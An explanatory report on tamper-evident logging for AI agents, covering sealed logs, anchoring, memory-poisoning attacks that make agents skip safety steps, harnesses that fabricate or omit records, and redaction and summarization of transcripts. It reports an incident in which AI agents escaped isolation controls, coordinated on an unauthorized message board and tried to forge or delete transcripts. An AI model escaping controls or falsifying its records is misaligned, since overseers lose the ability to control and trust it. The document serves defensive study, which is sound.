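In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) later broke the two faster schemes and found errors in their published security proofs. The remaining scheme, the slowest of the three, takes 30 milliseconds per entry. That delay would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for each model response, but rechecking a long log before every response would take too long.

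### Sealing in the systemd journal

Almost all modern Linux distributions include journald, the logging program in systemd. It has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012, though the computer's owner has to set up the keys. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues examined how well the sealing works.

By default, journald uses a new key every 15 minutes. At the end of each period, it computes a MAC over the new entries and erases the old key. The owner keeps a verification key on another machine. *Practical Secure Logging* (Marson and Poettering, 2013) describes the method for generating the keys, which lets an auditor check one afternoon's entries without computing all the earlier keys. An intruder can still change anything logged in the current period, and an agent could make many payments in 15 minutes.

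Dörre and Ottenhues found three flaws that had been there from the beginning, and the worst defeated the protection completely. The verification tool checked whether newer entries had been sealed with an old key, but not whether older entries had been sealed with a newer one. An intruder who broke in at 10:05 could rewrite entries from 9:00 and seal them with the current key, and the altered entries would pass verification.

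Another flaw let intruders cut off the end of a log. Journald wrote no seal for a period without entries, so a period that an intruder had deleted looked the same as a quiet one. The remaining flaw let an intruder hide entries from searches, such as a search for one program's messages. The entries were still in the file, but the seals didn't protect the index that searches used.

The researchers reported the flaws in January 2023. Version 255 of systemd, released that December, fixed the worst flaw and most of the cut-off problem, but an intruder may still be able to cut off some entries if journald stopped and restarted during the last full period before the break-in. The developers did not adopt the patch for hidden entries when they adopted the other two. NIST's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail* (2023) lists that flaw as disputed and notes that the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings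 was a security vulnerability.

The attacks worked because the surrounding software didn't check enough, and none required breaking the MAC or recovering an erased key. An agent's log could easily have the same weakness if its verifier checks that each tag is valid but not that the right key produced it. Dörre and Ottenhues also designed a corrected scheme and proved it secure, assuming the underlying cryptography is sound.

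Few people seem to use systemd's forward-secure sealing. A systemd developer removed it from a Linux package after asking Fedora's developers whether anyone needed it. The only reply came from someone who had tried it once, according to Jędrzejewski-Szmek's *Drop forward-secure-sealing code from sd-journal and tools*. In July 2023, the same developer proposed removing it from systemd itself in *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal*, but version 255 still included it. The Ghaf project does use it, and its *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* describes a service that checks the seals every hour and each time the machine starts.

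### Copies held by outsiders

Forward security protects a log from intruders but not necessarily from its owner. A dishonest shop could keep k₁ instead of erasing it and rewrite the log when a customer complains. To prevent this, someone outside the shop needs a copy of the log's latest fingerprint, known as an anchor.

Crosby and Wallach's history tree, a tree-based log, makes such copies practical for large logs because its proofs are short. Once an auditor has saved a tree head, the shop can't rewrite the entries covered by that head without being detected, even if it has kept every key.

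But a dishonest shop could show the auditor one log and the customer another. Each log would be consistent, so neither person would notice the difference without comparing tree heads. This is called a split view, and it is a known risk for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), Certificate Transparency's designers wanted users to compare tree heads but left the method to later work. One later solution is to have several independent witnesses sign each head before anyone accepts it.

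Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several ways to anchor an agent's log.

| Type of anchor | What a verifier has to trust | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint | The holder of the signing key | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Low |
| Timestamping service | The service's operator | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps working | Medium |

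Some argue that a blockchain is the only option for companies that haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. If the companies can agree, a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. For a shop's internal checks, a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough.

Even with a blockchain, a verifier has to know which account belongs to the shop. The blockchain holds only the fingerprint, so someone still has to keep the actual records.

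### Three systems for recording agents

Three designs from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. They rely on outside copies and ordinary signatures instead of keys that change with each entry, so none of them is forward-secure in Schneier and Kelsey's sense. Once a fingerprint is out of an intruder's reach, stealing the shop's keys doesn't help the intruder change the entries that fingerprint covers. The newest entries stay exposed until the next anchor, whereas a key that changes with each entry protects them almost immediately.

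#### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues record each action an agent takes, including the tool call, its result, any human approval and the documents the agent used. Their software links the records in a hash chain and groups them into batches, normally of 100. It puts each batch in a Merkle tree and combines the tree's head M with the fingerprint of the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

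The software then publishes Rₜ on a blockchain. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next one no longer matches the batch before it.

The researchers tested the system on a log of 10,000 simulated events, tampering at ten different positions. The hash chain alone caught nine out of ten edits and nine out of ten deletions. It missed only changes to the last event, because there was no later event to reveal them. With Merkle trees added, the system caught every edit and deletion. A sensible intruder would also recompute the fingerprints. In the closest test to this, the researchers recorded a different but internally consistent continuation of the log. The system detected it in all ten cases, but only by comparing it with the anchors. Detecting that the end of the log was cut off after a break-in also requires a copy of the log on another machine.

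Recording an event typically took 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for ordinary logging. The increase is about 27 microseconds, although the paper's abstract describes roughly the whole 48 as added time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the software had to prepare an anchor.

The price depends on how often the system publishes an anchor. The table gives the cost for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second, on Ethereum and on a cheaper network built on top of it.

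| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cheaper network | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

With 100 events per anchor, this comes to about 0.002 cents per event on the cheaper network and 7 cents on Ethereum. The researchers measured the computation each anchor needs but assumed the fees, which change constantly.

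#### NovaFabric

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system stores the record of each agent run in a set of files called a Run Capsule. The agent's machine first saves events unsigned, so that signing doesn't slow the agent. In larger installations, a separate program then collects the events and signs them in batches. Another signature covers the finished capsule. An outside service adds a timestamp, and a Merkle log records the capsule. Independent witnesses sign the log's heads to prevent split views, where different readers see different versions of the log.

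An intruder on the agent's machine could change events before the collector signs them. Someone who steals the signing key can also produce a false capsule, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it. But replacing an old capsule would be harder, because the false one would have a newer timestamp and wouldn't match log heads that other people had already saved.

In tests, the verification software rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. An experiment with 314 machines measured how fast the system could receive capsules. The system lost none, but it handled at most 61.6 requests per second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. These figures don't show how long it takes to seal an individual entry.

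#### A "black box" for agents

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes an architecture similar to Agent Flight Recorder but does not test it or measure its overhead. The proposal responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around the isolation controls in an internal security test and accessed other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Brömme, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. They also documented attempts to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. When the agent itself is the intruder, as in this case, it is a serious mistake to keep the only record where the agent can reach it.

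Brömme recommends anchoring the most important events immediately and grouping routine messages into periodic batches. In the refund example, the shop might anchor a manager's approval at once but leave the customer's greeting for the next batch. This would give an attacker less time to tamper with the most important records, without the overhead of anchoring every message separately.

An anchor proves only that a record existed by a certain time, not that it was accurate. If several agents submit records at once, the order on the blockchain may also differ from the order of events. Brömme therefore suggests that a separate controller number and link the events before anchoring them.

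### Checking the log before the agent acts

Schneier and Kelsey designed their method to detect tampering after it has happened. Suppose someone changes the refund date in the chat database at 10:02, and the agent pays the customer at 10:03. If an auditor compares the database with the log at 11:00, the shop will learn about the edit, but only after the payment has been made. To prevent the payment, the harness has to compare the stored transcript with a trusted record before it calls the model.

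With a forward-secure MAC, the harness can't check old tags by itself because it has erased the keys, so it has to contact the verifier before each call. But Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their method, because it can send each entry there as soon as it writes it. Most agents already contact a model provider on every turn, so many teams could use this simpler arrangement. Changing keys is more useful for agents that sometimes work offline, or as a backup when the connection fails.

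A public-key scheme lets the harness check old entries without contacting anyone. But an intruder who controls the harness can skip the check, so a separate system, such as the payment service, would have to do it before releasing any money. The forged message 4 would still pass, because the intruder wrote it with the current key. To stop that payment, the service would have to require a manager's signed approval, as in Rajagopalan and Rao's design, and the signing key would have to be kept off the shop's machine.

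## What if the component that writes the record is compromised?

Forward-secure logging protects the entries a harness wrote before a break-in. It can't help when the harness itself writes false entries, or when an intruder controls another program, such as a plugin, that has permission to write to the store.

A valid signature shows who wrote an entry but not whether the entry is true, because verification doesn't check what happened outside the store. If a compromised plugin records that a manager approved a refund and signs the entry with its own key, the signature is valid even if no manager ever saw the request.

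A hash chain stays intact if the harness pays a refund and never records it, because the head hash depends only on the entries in the chain.

### False notes about safety checks

Agents often keep notes on finished work so that they don't have to repeat it. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack called FARMA, in which an attacker adds false notes that the agent has already completed a safety step, and the agent then skips that step. The attacker can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin, but can't change its code or instructions.

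The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of agent, model and defence. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent performed the safety step with an empty memory and skipped it with the false notes. An agent that imports medical records skipped validation in every trial, whether it ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B. On GPT-4o-mini, a question-answering agent skipped its verification step in 52% of trials, and a shopping agent skipped comparing products in 48%.

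Karamchandani and colleagues think the medical agent did worst because it could use only its notes, while the other two could also see search results or product listings. The study doesn't show how well false notes would work among many genuine ones, because the comparison runs started with an empty memory.

A-MemGuard, which checks memories for consistency, made no difference for the medical agent and lowered the other two rates only to 46% and 38%. SENTINEL, a text filter the researchers designed, cut the rates to between 0% and 6% and rejected none of 326 genuine notes. However, it gave almost no protection against reworded false notes.

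### Proof-of-Execution Memory

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, propose a defence that ignores what the notes say. It keeps a separate ledger of the safety steps the agent has actually performed. Only the code that runs the agent's actions can write to this ledger, and it adds an entry each time a safety step runs. A MAC links the entries in a chain:

tᵢ = MAC(k, aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ₋₁)

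Here aᵢ is the action, xᵢ is the item it concerned, sᵢ is the step number, and tᵢ₋₁ is the tag on the previous entry. Only the trusted code has the key k, so a plugin that can write to the agent's memory can't produce a valid ledger entry.

When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, the trusted code checks the ledger first:

1. It recomputes every tag to make sure the chain is intact.
2. It looks for an entry showing that the same step ran for the same item.
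3. If it finds one, it allows the agent to skip the step.
4. If it finds none, or if the chain is broken, it runs the step.

In the refund example, the safety step could be the order lookup. Suppose the agent reads a false note that it has already checked this order and found the refund period still open. The ledger has no lookup for the order, so the code runs one and the agent sees the real date. Deleting ledger entries wouldn't help an intruder, because the agent would only repeat more checks.

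But an entry records that a check ran, not what it found. If the agent had already looked up the order and learned that the period was over, it could rely on the ledger to justify skipping another lookup, and a false note about the result could still mislead it.

### How well it worked

Rahman and Kim tested medical, question-answering and shopping scenarios like those in the FARMA study. They ran 180 trials per model with plainly worded false notes and 300 with reworded ones. Without a defence, the plain notes succeeded in every trial on every model. The reworded notes succeeded in 295 of 300 trials on GPT-4o, 294 on GPT-4o-mini and 133 on Llama-3.1-8B. With Proof-of-Execution Memory, none succeeded on any model.

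In a separate set of runs, they compared it with other kinds of defence. The table shows how often the reworded notes succeeded, and its last column shows how often agents could still skip a step they really had completed earlier.

| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99% to 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66% to 67% |
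| Removing unusual notes | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signing every note | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98% to 100% |
| Always performing the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% to 100% |

Signing the notes didn't help, because the compromised plugin was an authorized writer and its false notes had valid signatures. SENTINEL blocked about a third of legitimate skips, since genuine notes about completed checks can resemble false ones. Proof-of-Execution Memory never blocked a skip that the ledger supported. The small shortfall on Llama occurred because the model sometimes repeated a check it could have skipped.

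Always performing the step stopped every attack too. The agent still finishes its task and loses only the time spent on repeated checks, so Rahman and Kim are too harsh in calling this approach "entirely useless". A shop could easily look up an order again before every refund. The ledger is more useful when a check is slow or needs a person's attention.

All three models date from 2024, so the success rates without a defence are a poor guide to current agents. The 0% rate with Proof-of-Execution Memory should hold for newer models, because the trusted code overrides the model's decision whenever the ledger has no matching entry. Rahman and Kim conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because the small Llama model followed the reworded notes least often. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the plain notes worked equally well on all three.

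With 1,000 entries in the ledger, the check took 1.46 milliseconds, or about 0.12% of the time GPT-4o-mini needed for one decision. With 100,000 entries it took 150 milliseconds, because the software verifies the whole chain every time. It could avoid most of this work by storing the last tag it verified. These times are for a ledger held in memory, and saving each entry safely to disk would take longer.

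The defence protects only the decisions that developers connect to the ledger. If a false note leads the agent to take some other harmful action, the code doesn't check that action. Entries don't expire unless the developer sets a time limit, so a check from last year would still justify skipping one today. An intruder who gets the key, or can make the trusted code record a step, can defeat the whole scheme.

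Two related designs produce signed evidence for every tool call, not just for safety steps. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key the model doesn't have. If the model refers to a call that never happened, there is no receipt for it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) has a separate program between the agent and its tools sign the receipts, which also distinguish a call the program rejected from one that ran and failed.

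### Why a signed log can't prove that nothing went wrong

A receipt can show that a check took place, but a shop may also need to show an auditor that something never happened, such as its agent paying a refund without a manager's approval. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log written by the agent can't support this kind of claim, even if every entry has a valid signature.

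In one possible history, the agent pays refunds A and B, both with approval. In another, it also pays refund C without approval and leaves C out of its log. The shop's claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell whether the claim is true. An outside copy of the chain head doesn't help, because refund C was never in the chain.

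Disproving the claim is much easier. One payment without an approval is enough, as long as the auditor has a complete list of approvals from a system the agent can't alter.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The auditor could not have found the extra email from the log, but can now investigate it. It doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule, since a person may have used the same account.

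Approvals need independent evidence too. If the only record of a manager's approval is in the agent's log, an auditor can't tell a real approval from a false one. Zhao and colleagues recommend a record from the system that grants permission, showing exactly what the person approved. For a refund, that would include the amount and the recipient.

The proof is short and follows almost directly from its assumptions, one of which is that the independent records are accurate. The researchers didn't test the method on a real system. The method's practical value is in showing auditors what to ask for. The EU's AI Act will require many high-risk systems to support automatic logging from December 2027, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

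### Twenty-eight false records

Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested what happens when a harness writes a false record. The researchers modified aider, an open-source harness for coding agents. In 14 runs, the modified harness left one of the model's replies out of its record. In 14 others, it added a passage the model had never written, which said that all the software tests had passed. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

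Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness, in which a separate program recorded every request to the model, every reply, every process the agent started and every file it changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating text found only in the ledger as an omission and text found only in the record as a fabrication. This comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

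The hash chain was certain to fail, because the harness computed it over whatever the harness itself wrote. The test was also easy for the outside ledger, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. They therefore ran a harder test on 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, using comparison rules they had set beforehand. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

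People and models that read only the record did much worse. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Omissions also happen without an attacker. SWE-agent, another open-source harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem and a similar one with unexpected arguments caused most of the gaps in SWE-agent's records. In total, the records were missing 37 of GPT-5.5's 412 tool calls, across 19 of 28 runs, yet each record looked complete.

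Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model did most of this review, and a model from another company agreed with 15 of its 16 verdicts.

### What an outside log can miss

An outside log can also contain a falsehood if the harness gives the model false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues made a harness report a failed software test to the model as a pass. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result as the harness's record. But the outside program had also recorded whether each process succeeded or failed, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

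If a compromised harness changes the date in message 3 before the model first reads it, a log of the model's traffic will contain the wrong date. The order system's own signature would still reveal the change.

The company that runs the outside log could also rewrite it. To guard against this, Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the copies stored by the model provider, and all 708 calls from the 84 runs matched exactly. But in later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so an auditor would have to trust the company for the rest.

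The outside ledger added about a millisecond to each model call. The researchers' implementation used 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, mainly because some harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version. Without these repeated copies, it would need 1.08 times as much.

### Recording an action before it happens

A crash can lose the newest entries even when no program is compromised. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a way to prevent this. Before each tool call, the agent must request permission from a separate service, which saves its decision in a hash chain before replying. If the service can't save the decision, it returns an error, and an agent set to fail closed doesn't make the call.

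Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure, including database crashes, network failures and full disks. The tests covered 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the chain. For comparison, Shaw also set the database to confirm each entry before writing it to disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. Every chain still passed verification because the lost entries were at the end.

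The method can also produce the opposite error, a record of something that didn't happen. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client never received it, and another 4,548 decisions arrived too late to use. An auditor therefore can't assume that every approved refund in the chain was paid, and would have to check the payment service's own records.

Waiting for each entry to reach the database also limits speed. On a laptop, one customer organization's chain could handle about 58 decisions per second before delays grew too long. That would be plenty for most organizations, but a database farther away would lower the limit sharply. Shaw built both the system and the test. By default, the system lets the agent act when the service doesn't respond, so an organization that wants the guarantee has to change that setting.

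*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes the general principle that if software can't take an action until its entry is in the log, every such action has an entry. The guarantee fails if there is any way to take the action without logging it. For example, if the agent can also access the payment system with an old password, it can issue refunds that never appear in the log.

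### What each remedy still requires people to trust

No design removes this dependence on coverage. The design goals of *Agent Flight Recorder* cover only events that reach the recorder and explicitly exclude ensuring that every event reaches it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) assumes that the record is complete and the signing key is safe, and notes that how often these assumptions fail depends on how well the system is operated, not on cryptography.

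*HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks. The recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware and number their entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. The record still misses anything that passes through a route without a recorder.

The table compares the remedies by what they add and what a shop would still have to trust.

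| Remedy | What it adds | What the shop must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures or a hash chain made by the harness | Detects later edits by others | Everything the harness writes |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | Stops the agent from skipping a check that never ran | The code that runs actions, its key, and the list of protected decisions |
| A ledger outside the harness | Reveals omissions and false entries | The ledger's operator, and that the harness can't bypass it |
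| Recording before acting | Prevents crashes from losing decisions | The permission service, its database and operator, and that every action needs permission |
| Records from a gateway or payment service | Reveals actions missing from the agent's log | The service's operator, and that no action can avoid it |

The payment service is a natural place to keep the independent record of refunds, because the money has to pass through it. If the service lists 11 refunds and the agent's log lists 10, the shop doesn't have to trust the agent to know that the log is missing one. To learn whether a manager approved the unlogged refund, the shop needs a separate record, kept by the approval system.

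## How can a protected history still be shortened, corrected or erased?

A strict integrity check flags every change to a stored history, but companies often have good reasons to make one. A long conversation eventually exceeds what the model can read at once. A customer may paste in a card number or ask the company to delete personal data. The company may find an injected instruction days later, give its agent new tools, or switch to another model.

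The table shows how each change affects a hash chain or Anthropic's prefix check, and how published systems handle it.

| Reason for the change | Effect on the check | How published systems handle it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation is too long | Deleting old messages breaks the chain and invalidates later thinking blocks | The provider shortens or summarizes what the model reads |
| A message contains a secret or personal data | Deleting it has the same effect | The shop also removes the later thinking, or uses a log that chains only fingerprints |
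| Someone finds injected text | Deleting it has the same effect | The shop also removes the later thinking, or restores an earlier state |
| The agent needs different tools | Editing the tool list invalidates earlier thinking blocks | A new entry in the conversation adds or removes the tool |
| The shop changes models | No error, but the new model may be unable to read the old thinking | The harness keeps sending the full history |
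| A customer rewords a question | Later messages no longer match | A new branch keeps both versions |

### Adding instead of rewriting

The simplest way to pass both checks is to add new messages without changing earlier ones. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* recommends this and lists common edits that cause errors, such as removing a turn, rebuilding the tool list, or deleting a reminder that the harness added for one turn. New instructions can go in a system message at the current point in the conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly let developers add tools partway through.

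Temporary reminders used to require editing the history, because the harness inserted the reminder and deleted it on the next request. OpenRouter describes a newer option in which the developer marks the reminder as temporary. The harness keeps sending it, but the model no longer receives it after the next turn, so the earlier history doesn't change.

Switching models needs more care because some models don't accept system messages partway through a conversation. The harness has to leave those messages out of its requests to these models. Anthropic warns that if the harness doesn't restore the messages when it returns to the first model, the API may treat their absence as an edit and reject the request.

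Adding a message also works for some corrections. If the order system returned the wrong date in message 3, the shop can add a message with the right date, and the original remains as evidence of what information the agent had when it refused. But the model now receives both dates and may follow the old one, as agents often did with revoked rules in the test by Shen and colleagues. Labelling the correction clearly may help.

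### Removing a secret

A correction doesn't help when the old text must be removed. Anthropic's rule for injected text also covers secrets and personal data, and it requires developers to remove every thinking block after the point where the text first appears.

Suppose the refund customer's first message includes a card number, and messages 2 and 4 each contain a thinking block. The shop would have to delete the number and both blocks. If the number first appeared in message 3, the shop could keep the block in message 2.

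This rule exists partly because the later blocks would fail the prefix check anyway, but probably more because the model may have repeated the card number in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that thinking blocks can contain private information that nobody can see by inspecting the transcript, because the blocks are encrypted. The shop can't search a block for the number or cut out one line, so it has to delete the whole block. It should also search the visible replies and tool calls, where the agent may have repeated the number.

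Similarly, even after the shop deletes an injected instruction, the model's later reasoning may still reflect what the attacker wanted.

### What the lost reasoning costs

Without its earlier reasoning, the model may have to write more as it thinks through the same problem again, though Anthropic gives no figures for this. The input can also cost more. Providers cache a processed copy of the start of a conversation so they don't have to process it again on every turn. According to Anthropic, dropping a thinking block changes the cached text from that point onward, so the provider may have to process that part again.

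Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made the company's coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly lose its reasoning. A change on 26 March 2026 was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but the bug cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic thinks the resulting cache misses also made customers reach their usage limits sooner. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

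This was much worse than a single deletion, so a shop that removes one card number should expect a smaller and briefer loss. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the agent's reasoning about the current task disappeared. Two other changes also lowered Claude Code's quality that spring, so the complaints can't be attributed to lost reasoning alone.

### Shortening what the model reads

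A provider can shorten the model's input without changing the stored transcript. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that removes old tool results just before the conversation reaches the model. By default, it starts when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens, and it keeps the three most recent tool calls and their results. A placeholder marks where a result was removed. The shop's copy stays complete, so its hash chain and thinking blocks remain valid.

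However, an intact transcript no longer shows exactly what the model read. If the API had removed message 3 from a much longer refund conversation, the agent would have seen its refusal but not the date that justified it. The API reports how many results it removed, and the shop needs to save that report to explain the agent's decision later.

### Why a summary needs its own signature

Summarizing a conversation, which providers call compaction, saves more space but creates a harder integrity problem. The signatures on the five refund messages show that nobody has changed those messages, but they don't cover a summary written afterwards, because it is new text. The summary needs its own signature, which can't show whether the summary is accurate.

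AWS's *Compaction* describes how signed summaries work for some Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. The harness asks the API for a summary and receives readable text with a signature. On the next request, it sends the summary in place of the old messages, and the API rejects the summary if anyone has altered it. The signature also covers a list of any tools added or removed during the conversation.

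But the signature doesn't prove that the original messages were genuine. If a false date in message 3 got past the earlier checks, the summary could repeat it and still have a valid signature. The server keeps no state between requests, so the shop has to save the original messages itself if it wants to compare them with the summary later.

OpenAI returns the summary in encrypted form and says it is not meant for people to interpret. The encryption hides the contents from an intruder who reads the store, but it also prevents the shop from checking whether the summary correctly records a promise to a customer.

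A harness can also write its own summary. OpenClaw, for example, saves the summary as a new transcript entry and keeps recent messages intact. A hash chain can cover this entry like any other. On Claude models that run the prefix check, though, the type of summary determines whether the recent messages can keep their thinking blocks, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains.

| Type of summary | Who decides when to summarize | Do recent messages keep their thinking? |
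|---|---|---|
| The API writes one on request | The developer | Yes, under certain conditions |
| The API writes one at a set length | The API | No |
| The developer's software writes one | The developer | No |

### What a summary can lose

In one Anthropic example, the company's developer software replaces a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens with a summary of 2,000 to 3,000. The model's standard instructions are to keep decisions, the reasons for them, and any promises to the user, so a good summary of the refund conversation would include the refusal. Anthropic doesn't measure how often summaries keep such details, but it advises against this method for tasks that depend on precise recall of early details or on the exact values of many variables.

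A summary can also distort what it keeps, for example by recording a customer's unverified remark as fact.

Anthropic's software can also remove a tool call from the history if the call is still waiting for its result when summarizing starts. The model then repeats the call if it still seems necessary. Repeating an order lookup is harmless, but the shop would need another way to prevent a duplicate payment.

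The software may also summarize too early, so the agent loses detail unnecessarily. In one of Anthropic's examples, the software counts about 334,000 tokens after a web search because it counts the same cached text several times, although the conversation itself may contain only 63,000.

### Erasing text without breaking the chain

A company that receives a deletion request may want to erase a customer's words but keep proof of what its agent did. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a log that allows this, which is part of aiAuthZ, a gateway that decides whether an agent may use a tool. In tests on 15 models, the gateway blocked every forbidden call the models attempted, as expected, because its rules denied those tools to the attacker.

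The log's hash chain covers a fingerprint of each message instead of the message itself. In simplified form, entry i has the hash

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ H(mᵢ) ‖ dᵢ)

where mᵢ is the message and dᵢ is the gateway's decision. The log stores the message separately in encrypted form. To erase it, the gateway deletes the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted, and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. H(mᵢ) is still there, so an auditor can recompute every hash without the original text.

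Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying the key needed to decrypt the data. But aiAuthZ encrypts all its sensitive data under one master key, so destroying that key would erase everyone's messages. Deleting the encrypted text avoids this problem, but someone could still recover a message from an old backup if the gateway still has the key. If each customer had a separate key, the shop could make every copy of a customer's messages unreadable by destroying that key, provided it had no backup of the key.

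After a redaction, several things remain visible:

- that an event took place, and its position in the log
- whether the gateway allowed or refused the action
- the fingerprint of the erased text
- the record of the redaction.

The log also records the reason for each decision. One of Kodathala's examples includes the path of a file the agent tried to open, so a similar entry could reveal personal information if the path contained a customer's name.

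Nobody can compute a message from its SHA-256 fingerprint, but anyone who guesses the exact text can confirm the guess by hashing it. This matters little for a long message, but a computer can try every possible phone number or one-word answer. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing would prevent this, but Kodathala doesn't describe doing so.

Because the hashes don't cover the encrypted text, an intruder could also delete a message without breaking the chain, so an auditor has to check that every missing message has a matching redaction record. Kodathala's 58 software tests, which cover erasure, all passed, but the paper doesn't test erasure in a real deployment.

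This method also doesn't satisfy Anthropic's prefix check. If the shop used it for the refund transcript, it could erase the card number and keep its own chain valid. But Anthropic would receive a different message 1, so the shop would still have to remove the later thinking blocks.

### Software faults that look like tampering

Ordinary bugs can cause the same errors as an intruder. Besides the prefix check, Anthropic's API checks that the thinking blocks in the model's latest message come back unmodified. According to Anthropic, this check most often fails because the harness drops one type of encrypted block or rebuilds the message instead of returning it as received. If the saved message is damaged, resending the request produces the same error, and the session can't continue until the harness repairs its copy.

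The developer omer-koren (2026) reported a case like this in April. After an agent's software shortened a conversation, it damaged the signatures on the latest thinking blocks, and Amazon's Bedrock service returned an error. The software could recover automatically from some other thinking-block errors, but it didn't detect this one, so even users who had turned on automatic resumption were stuck. The developer's fix made the recovery feature detect the error.

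Automatic recovery keeps customers from losing their sessions, but it can also hide an attack. If a harness responds to every prefix error by dropping the affected thinking and retrying, it will do the same after an intruder's edit.

The prefix error's description usually includes what changed, such as the system prompt, the tool list or the first message that differs. Anthropic intends this description for people and logs, and warns developers not to write code that relies on its exact wording. A shop that records its own edits can compare them with the error. If the error points to message 3 and the shop has no record of changing it, the shop should investigate before the agent pays anyone.
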